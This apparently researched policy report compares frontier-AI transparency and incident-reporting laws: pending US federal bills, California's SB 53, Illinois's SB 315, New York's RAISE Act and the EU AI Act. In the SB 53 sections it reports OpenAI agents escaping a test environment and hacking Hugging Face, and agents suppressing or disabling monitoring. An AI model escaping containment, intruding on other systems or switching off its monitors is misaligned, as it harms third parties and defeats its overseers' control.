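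The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding of risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic's draft bill would leave the decision to a judge instead.

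Under Anthropic's draft, serious incident reports would also go to Commerce, but outside evaluators, not developers, would have to register. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the draft covers developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual research spending exceeds $1 billion, so a laboratory with no product could be covered based on its spending alone. CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

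On 19 November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety plans and incident reports and give the government emergency powers over dangerous models. The sponsors were still seeking advice on the bill's wording, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Trahan released a revised summary of the FRONTIER Act the same day. Her new version would require more incident reporting, along with disclosures and audits when developers use AI to build better AI, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

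None of these bills is likely to become law in December 2026. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any new law as uncertain.

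### Attempts to override state law

Since the federal duty ended, only state laws have required reports on frontier models in the US. Congress could displace them through pre-emption, the rule that a valid federal law prevails over state law on the same subject. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some federal broadband money from states whose laws he considered onerous. It also reports that the White House asked Congress the following March for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

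In February 2026 the administration also wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring public safety plans and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill had cleared a House committee without opposition but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, plans to bring it back.

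Proposals in Congress have become less restrictive of state law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June. The FRONTIER Act, which followed a month later, would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Despite the word "new", Trahan's office named existing laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Her November revision would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws survive.

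*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate on 1 December at which Fiefia objected that a three-year freeze would stop states from responding to new risks. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, argued for a single national standard because conflicting state laws are especially expensive for small businesses. That argument is reasonable for laws on chatbots or age checks, but weak for laws with a threshold of 10^26, which the Bureau thought no more than 15 companies exceeded in 2024. Those companies could still face overlapping paperwork, since under Trahan's revised bill a large developer might have to register with both Commerce and New York.

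## California and Illinois: public reports with confidential summaries

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers publish some documents on their own websites and send others confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law creates no registry of models, so anyone who wants a list of the covered models has to compile it from the companies' sites.

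The Act's supporters want it to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Ziosi wrote with a dozen others for the Carnegie Endowment, explains the approach, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. One of the writers now works for the Office of Emergency Services and another, Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, so the group has ties to the regulator and to a company it regulates. The Act is weaker on checking than on disclosure. The Office must review developers' incident reports, but the Act gives it no power to inspect a company or demand more documents.

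### Who has to file

The Act, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general use and adaptable to many tasks. A specialised biological model therefore falls outside the law, regardless of its capabilities. Biden's order and the McKernon proposal both set a much lower threshold for such models.

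A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A company may therefore have to send the state an incident report about a model it hasn't finished.

The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens. By the rule of six, that takes 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold. If the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies. The same model would stay below the threshold under the narrower count that Heim and Koessler prefer.

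The Act is less clear about companies that refine another company's model. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for both the original training run and later changes, so it seems to cover every altered copy of a frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". A start-up that uses 10^22 operations to adapt a downloaded model has used almost none of the total, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's one-third rule to settle cases in between.

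A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. All revenue counts, including revenue unrelated to AI. As under the FRONTIER Act, a well-funded laboratory with little revenue avoids the most demanding duties.

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators made concessions to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million, dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027, and the Legislature decides whether to adopt them. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a developer is covered, which is difficult now because the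 Act doesn't require developers to publish their training compute.

### Four kinds of document

Most of the Act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

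| Document | Who prepares it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Reviewed every year; material changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with extra content from large ones | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone |
| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Officials with a specific need to know |
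| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State officials, who may pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government |

The safety framework, which the statute calls a "frontier AI framework", describes a company's general approach to catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability levels at which the company considers a model dangerous, what it does when a model reaches them, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The company chooses the levels and the precautions, and no official approves them.

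The company must then follow the framework and can be fined for breaking it. This turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. For example, a company could write "We consider outside testing where appropriate," which is nearly impossible to break, instead of "We will not release a model above this level until two outside teams have tested it," which is easy to enforce. The Act does require a company to publish its justification whenever it materially changes the framework, so anyone comparing versions can at least see when a promise has been weakened.

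### What a transparency report contains

The transparency report is the closest thing in SB 53 to a registry entry, because it describes one model. A developer with $200 million in revenue that releases a chatbot just above the compute threshold could fit its report on one page. The report would give the company's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces (such as text or images), its intended uses and any general restrictions on use.

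The only safety information on that page would be the restrictions. The developer wouldn't have to say how large the model is, what data it used, how its weights are protected, or whether anyone had tested it for dangerous abilities.

If the same company had $2 billion in revenue, it would also have to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else it did to follow its framework. A reader could then learn that the company had tested whether the model helps people make biological weapons, and what it concluded. The reader still wouldn't learn the training compute, the hardware, or the number of parameters or tokens. The Act doesn't prescribe any test, so two companies could reach the same reassuring conclusion by very different methods.

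California's approach is nearly the reverse of the McKernon proposal, which would collect the technical measurements and keep test results confidential. The drawback of California's approach is that nobody can check a one-paragraph summary of a biological weapons test without repeating the test or seeing the full results.

A developer can comply by including the required information in a longer system card or model card, which the leading companies were already publishing. This saves work, but a reader may not know whether a developer published a card because the law required it. A missing report is as ambiguous as a missing entry in Hadfield's scheme.

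Definitions limit reporting in two more ways. Using a model inside the company, or giving it to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it, doesn't count as deployment and so doesn't require a report. The Act also leaves each large developer to explain in its framework when a changed model is different enough to need a new report, so a company that releases frequent small updates might go a long time between reports.

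### Redaction

A developer may remove passages from the documents it publishes if necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it can without revealing what it removed, and keep the full text for five years.

Suppose a framework describes how the company would detect someone copying its model weights. The company could redact the details and note that it removed a description of its security monitoring because the details would help an intruder. Readers would know that the passage exists and roughly what it covers. An investigator could later compare the note with the unredacted text, which discourages a company from citing "public safety" to hide an embarrassing result.

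However, the Act requires developers to keep the full text of their published documents but not to file it, so no one in government receives it automatically. The Attorney General would have to obtain it through an investigation or a lawsuit. California officials otherwise have the same published text as everyone else.

The rule may also matter less than it seems to, because much of what the Act requires is a summary or a general description. A developer that leaves a fact out of a summary hasn't redacted it, so it doesn't have to mention the omission. The omission would be a violation only if it made the summary inadequate or misleading. The later discussion of confidentiality considers whether the permitted grounds for redaction are the right ones.

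### What only officials see

The most sensitive models may be those a company uses only internally, because they are often newer than anything on sale and may have fewer safeguards. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months unless they notify the Office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The Office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

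The confidential summaries give California information that registration before release would miss. They still provide much less than the Commerce Department's quarterly reports would have, since SB 53 doesn't require developers to report planned training runs or computing clusters.

What counts as internal use is also somewhat uncertain, because the Act doesn't define it. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk lists a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, which suggests that development and use differ. If so, a company could argue that a model still being trained or tested isn't yet in internal use, and leave it out of the summaries.

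Developers report critical safety incidents to the same Office, through a form that the public may also use. Each report includes the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. If lives are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents. The exemption covers the whole record, so the Office can refuse a request for an incident report without identifying any dangerous passage in it. A developer that redacts a public document, by contrast, has to show that each removal is necessary. The Legislature said it exempted these records because they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident.

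Whistleblower reports have the same protection. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents can tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act, and their employer may not punish them for it. Chaudhry had asked for a confidential channel like this in the federal rule.

From 1 January 2027 the Office must produce an annual report for the Legislature and the Governor, with anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Anonymity will be hard to achieve because so few companies train models of this size. A description detailed enough to be useful could easily identify the developer, particularly if newspapers have already covered the incident, so the Office may report little more than the number of incidents.

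### The incident that the definition missed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considered the omission a mistake.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. An event qualifies if it fits one of four descriptions:

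- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

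Nobody died or suffered physical injury in the Hugging Face attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The only remaining ground for reporting it is deception, but breaking out of a badly sealed environment isn't obviously a deception of the developer. The injury requirement also has the odd result that if a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights and hurt nobody, the theft alone would not be reportable.

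Deception may matter more in later cases. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. That is much closer to the fourth description, though it would still have to show a materially greater catastrophic risk. If OpenAI reported this, the exemption would prevent the public from obtaining a copy of the report.

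The 15-day deadline also has a weakness. It runs from discovery, so a careless company has less to report, as in the McKernon registry. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

OpenAI asked for a stronger law that August. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That would address both the definition and the incentive not to look for such conduct.

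### Enforcement

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. They apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for those that don't.

California's main action against a frontier developer rests on laws older than SB 53. By early October, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. An unfair competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute,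 so SB 53 might still play a part in the case.

The state says that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the disputed practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

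The dispute also shows how little the reporting system requires a company to tell the state, since officials needed a subpoena to ask about matters that the standard filings didn't cover. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office doesn't know the full extent of the problem because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) describes this as an accusation of stonewalling, which OpenAI disputes, saying it has engaged constructively.

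### What Illinois adds

New York adopted a version of the same duties before Illinois. The Illinois law, SB 315, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to require independent audits of large AI developers.

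Much of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats SB 53 almost word for word, including the thresholds, the contents of the transparency report, the grounds for redaction and the four descriptions of a critical safety incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would therefore not have to be reported in Illinois either.

Illinois tightens several of the duties. Developers must report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it occurred. A company that doesn't look for incidents can still avoid reporting them. Large developers must provide the risk summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for someone outside government to build the combined database that neither state requires. The maximum penalty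 rises to $3 million for a repeated violation.

Illinois will also have a register of developers. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the agency's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, three contacts and main owners. A private company must list everyone who holds at least 5% or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only holders of 50% or more, and often has no such holder. The agency will publish the list of developers without their contact details.

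This is registration in the strict sense, and the agency cannot refuse or suspend an entry. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

### The audits and their readers

A developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that hopes to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

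The auditor examines whether the company met its duties on the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries. Illinois's own requirement to publish a framework also begins in 2028. Because a developer must follow its framework, the auditor can test claims that outsiders can't check, such as whether the company ran an assessment before a release. The audit doesn't assess the quality of the framework, so a company with weak promises could keep them all and get a clean report. The required audit also doesn't cover incident reporting, because that duty is in a different part of the Act.

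The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted text of documents the company published with redactions. The company can require the auditor to read these documents on company premises, take no copies and limit any notes. The auditor then writes a report that covers compliance, significant departures from the rules and the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

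A private auditor sees more than the regulator does. Officials can ask for access to the audit report, but the Act allows redactions there too. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, although no provision requires a developer to hand one over. The state might obtain one through an investigation. Otherwise it depends on the auditor's judgment about material that its own officials can't read, so the auditor's quality matters a great deal.

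Illinois requires auditors to have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models but keeps no list of those who qualify. California will keep one under AB 1405, which became law in September 2026. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), by 1 January 2029 the state's Government Operations Agency must open a public AI Auditor Registry, give each auditor a registration number and let people report misconduct. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out audits the law covers without registering, and the state can remove an auditor that breaks the rules. The registry will list only auditors, not models or their developers, and is due to open a year after the first audits in Illinois begin.

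## New York: a public list of registered developers

Illinois's register of frontier developers closely follows one that New York created a few months earlier. From 1 January 2027, New York will likewise bar a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the state's costs. New York will also publish a list of the companies that have filed. These rules are part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which otherwise has the same thresholds and requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as California's SB 53.

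### How the Act became a disclosure law

The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. It also required developers to report safety incidents to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. The law firm Alston & Bird put the maximum penalty for a first violation at $10 million.

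Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). It replaced the entire 2025 text. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases, sets the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million, and sends incident reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The Act now allows a company to release a model that the 2025 text would have banned, provided the company files and publishes the required documents, follows its own safety framework and doesn't mislead anyone about the risks.

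Under the amending bill published by the New York State Senate, the Act covers only frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A Californian company that offers its chatbot to New Yorkers is covered, but a second model that the company trained and used only in Texas would seem to fall outside the Act. Companies that only host, license or build on someone else's model are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Act also exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities and Empire AI, the state's computing partnership with private partners.

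### What a company files

Section 1428 of the General Business Law, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the statement to give:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its main owners;
- three contacts, the first of whom receives inquiries from government bodies.

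The list contains no information about models. Developers would not have to give a model's name, size, release date or test results, and a company with one frontier model would fill in the same fields as a company with twenty. Readers who wanted to know about the models would have to look for the transparency reports on each company's website.

New York's list makes a missing document easier to interpret than it is in California. A company on the list has in effect admitted that it is a large frontier developer, so a missing safety framework would be good evidence of a violation. The list is less helpful for judging companies that aren't on it, and it leaves out frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less.

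An entry implies that the company has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Section 1428 sets no delay between filing and publication. If a large retailer started its first frontier training run in New York, it would have to register, and the list could reveal the project before the retailer announced it.

The office may be able to ask for more. Under section 1428, a statement must contain all the information the office requires. Section 1429 lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that help safety and transparency (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026). A rule making each company list its frontier models and their release dates would probably fit within that power, and could give New York a basic registry of models without a new statute.

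A company must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of a frontier model changes hands or the information in the statement changes materially. Oddly, a company that sells a model must file again but doesn't have to name the model. The section doesn't define a material change or give a number of days for reporting one. A new shareholder with 6% of a private company presumably counts as material, but a new third contact might not.

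Large developers together pay the whole cost of administering the Act in "pro rata shares" under section 1428, which doesn't specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each. If the Department divided the cost in proportion to revenue, a company earning $50 billion would pay a hundred times as much as one earning $500 million. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, although the office must review their incident reports too.

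### Will the owners' names be public?

New York sets the same ownership thresholds as Illinois, 5% for private companies and 50% for listed ones. Suppose a private company has investors with 30%, 12%, 6% and 4%, and another investor sold an 8% stake three years ago. The company would name all of them except the 4% holder. If it were publicly traded, it would name nobody. The difference matters less because federal securities law already requires most holders of more than 5% of a listed company's shares to disclose their stakes.

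The rules overlap when a listed company controls a private developer. If the parent owns 80% and the founders own 10%, the rule for private companies requires both names, while the rule for listed companies requires only the parent's. Section 1428 appears to apply both rules and doesn't specify which prevails.

It is unclear whether New York must publish the developers' owners, which would show, for instance, whether one investor had large stakes in several competing developers. The section requires "a list of large frontier developers who have filed disclosure statements" and forbids the office to include the contact details. Read narrowly, this requires only a list of company names. A broader reading is that the legislature expected the list to contain the rest of each statement, since it otherwise had no reason to exclude the contact details. The narrow reading fits the words better, and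 an office worried about complaints from investors could safely adopt it.

The owners' names could still become public. The Act exempts two kinds of filing from New York's Freedom of Information Law, but not disclosure statements, so a journalist could request the statements themselves. The office might withhold some names under the law's general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy, though the privacy argument would be much stronger for an individual than for an investment fund.

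The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also collect owners' names. According to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the public will probably be able to see the list of developers, but only the Commerce Department is sure to know who owns them.

### The portal and the two enforcers

The RAISE Portal opened on 10 November 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in the Department of Financial Services, runs it. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) had reported in September that the requirements would arrive in November. The Paypers and Infobae name OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that must register, but the state hasn't identified any. Two days after the opening, Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes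 the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) noted that the portal was behind a login and that neither the Act nor the official announcement named a company.

To register, a company sets up access to the portal, confirms that the person filing may act for it, and submits its statement. National Law Review also reports that, under the Department's guidance, large developers must send confidential summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April. A developer can ask for a different schedule, but DIGIT must agree. In California, the developer only has to notify the state of its chosen schedule.

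A new research centre at Binghamton University, funded with $55 million in donations and state money, will help DIGIT read the published safety frameworks and will also test advanced models itself. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the centre may be able to study only what companies disclose publicly. The Act might let DIGIT share the confidential summaries with the centre, if a centre at a state university counts as a "governmental entity".

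Attorney General Letitia James is responsible for bringing lawsuits. On 17 November she announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, to be led by Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her office, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit will also enforce the state's laws on chatbots and data security, so it will have to divide its time between these and the RAISE Act. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) places it in the office's Economic Justice Division.

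The unit was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). Two months earlier, James's office had urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. Such tips could be valuable because DIGIT otherwise depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. But the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection like SB 53's, so employees would have to rely on other laws if their employer retaliated.

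### Two kinds of penalty

Press reports on the Act usually mention penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These figures come from section 1427, which appears in the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). The Attorney General can sue for them when a large developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or transmit a required document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the Act prohibits;
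- fails to report an incident;
- breaks its own safety framework.

Section 1428 has a separate penalty for failing to register. After notice and a hearing, DIGIT can charge a company $1,000 for each day it has no statement on file or leaves false information uncorrected, and can also collect any unpaid share of the costs.

The Attorney General might also try to use the larger penalties against an unregistered company. A disclosure statement is arguably a document that the company must "transmit", and section 1428 allows its penalty to be added to others under the Act. The company could reply that the Act requires companies to transmit the risk summaries but to *file* the disclosure statement, and that legislators would have had little reason to set a penalty of $1,000 a day if $1 million was already available. Both arguments are reasonable, and the state hasn't indicated which it accepts.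 A spokesperson declined to give reporters details of how the state would act against companies that don't register, according to The Paypers.

A drafting mistake could give companies another argument against a penalty. The penalty in section 1428 applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without a statement, but the Act defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer." A court would probably still read the phrase as the legislature intended.

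Neither section lets DIGIT shut down an unregistered model, though the Attorney General might use her general power under other New York law to ask a court to stop persistent illegality in business. DIGIT also can't suspend a registered company, so the register has no equivalent of Hadfield's off-switch.

### Incident reports and the public-records exemption

Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours. Under section 1422, in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe so. If engineers noticed strange activity on Monday morning and found convincing evidence at noon on Wednesday, the report would be due by noon on Saturday, even if the investigation was still under way. The company could amend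 the report later.

New York, like California, requires a 24-hour alert for imminent danger. Under the Department's guidance, according to Infobae, the alert doesn't replace the report to DIGIT. A smaller developer that reports nothing faces no fine under either state's Act.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, but the state now uses the same definition of an incident, so developers would probably not have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face there either. Alston & Bird described the 2025 text of New York's law as significantly stricter than California's on incident reporting, partly because California's law covers only incidents that have happened.

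Incident reports are exempt from the Freedom of Information Law. The exemption appears to include reports from members of the public, because they arrive under the same section. Reports of risk assessments for internal use are exempt too. This second exemption refers to assessments under section 1421, although the duty to send summaries is in section 1422. It probably covers the summaries, since the assessments are part of the framework that section 1421 requires. DIGIT's anonymised annual report on incidents, like the one California requires, begins in 2028.

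Under the Act, if Congress or a federal agency adopted incident-reporting rules at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT could let developers follow those instead. Developers would have to send DIGIT a copy of each report at the same time as they sent it to the federal government. This option would matter only if federal law left the Act in force.

### Sharing reports between states

Only officials who can read confidential reports can use them, but an AI system that escapes its developer's control in New York could do damage anywhere. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the reports securely over a platform that financial regulators already use. He is concerned about unreleased models that companies run internally. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of one such model.

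New York's law lets DIGIT pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and nothing in section 1422 limits those entities to bodies in New York. DIGIT could therefore probably start sending reports to other states without waiting for the legislature.

Sharing reports would help some states more than others. A developer that operates in California, New York and Illinois must already report the same incident to all three. California could still gain time, because a report filed at New York's deadline could reach it up to 12 days before its own deadline. States without such a law would gain more, since they now depend on the news or on a developer's goodwill. The Legal 500 mentions that a few states have sued, or are considering it, after AI agents intruded on other organisations' websites. But in Narayan's own example, the Hugging Face attack, DIGIT might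 have had no incident report to share if the attack didn't have to be reported.

Getting reports back from other states could be harder. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* has a portal for the same two kinds of report, so the documents should be easy to exchange, but California's legal permission to share them is narrower. The California law, as published by Counsel Stack, lets officials send incident reports to "appropriate state agencies", which may mean only California's own. The provision doesn't mention the summaries of risks from internal use, the reports closest to Narayan's concern. California might have to change its law before officials could send those summaries.

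The platform also suits New York better than its partners. DIGIT belongs to a financial regulator, while California and Illinois send their reports to emergency management agencies. Those agencies would need access to a system built for other users. New York must restrict internal-use reports to people authorised to know the information. An exchange with users in dozens of states would need separate permissions for each document, and every additional account would give an attacker another way in. DIGIT could reduce this risk by sending short incident alerts widely and full summaries only to states that request them and can protect them.

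Public-records law is the most serious obstacle to sharing reports with other states. New York exempts the reports that DIGIT sends to other governmental entities, but only from its own Freedom of Information Law. If an agency in Ohio received a copy, for example, whether a journalist could obtain it would depend on Ohio's law. A promise of secrecy from the agency to DIGIT wouldn't normally override that law. DIGIT would therefore have to check each state's exemptions before sending anything, and some states might need new legislation to keep the reports confidential.

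## The EU's rules for general-purpose models

One regulator collects reports for all 27 EU member countries, so the EU doesn't need an exchange of reports like the one Narayan proposes. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has sole authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The rules apply to "providers", roughly the companies that put models on the EU market under their own names. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

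All providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The notification, testing and security duties described earlier apply only to models with "systemic risk", which is the risk that the most capable models cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of control.

The Act doesn't specify how large a general-purpose model must be, so the Commission suggested a size in its guidelines of July 2025. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) explains that a model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A larger model that only transcribes speech would not count, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A model that designs proteins but can't produce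 text would probably be excluded too, as it is in California. The guidelines aren't binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under the Act, a model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training such a model cost tens of millions of euros, well above Heim and Koessler's estimate for chip rental alone.

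Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to train a model with 10^11 parameters on 1.7 × 10^13 tokens. By the rule of six, training will take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, so the developer already knows the model will cross the threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, even if training lasts until summer and release comes in autumn. Under the guidelines, developers should make this estimate before the main training run. If a later round of refinement unexpectedly pushed a smaller model over the threshold, the two-week notification period would start then.

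The notice must include information showing that the model meets the threshold. It gives officials early warning of a large training run, as the Commerce Department's quarterly notices would have, though the EU doesn't ask about computing clusters. It is less clear whether a company must report a model it keeps for itself. A recital in the Act says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even when a company uses them purely for internal processes. But the duties fall on companies that put models on the EU market, so an American developer could argue that it doesn't have to report a model it will never offer in Europe.

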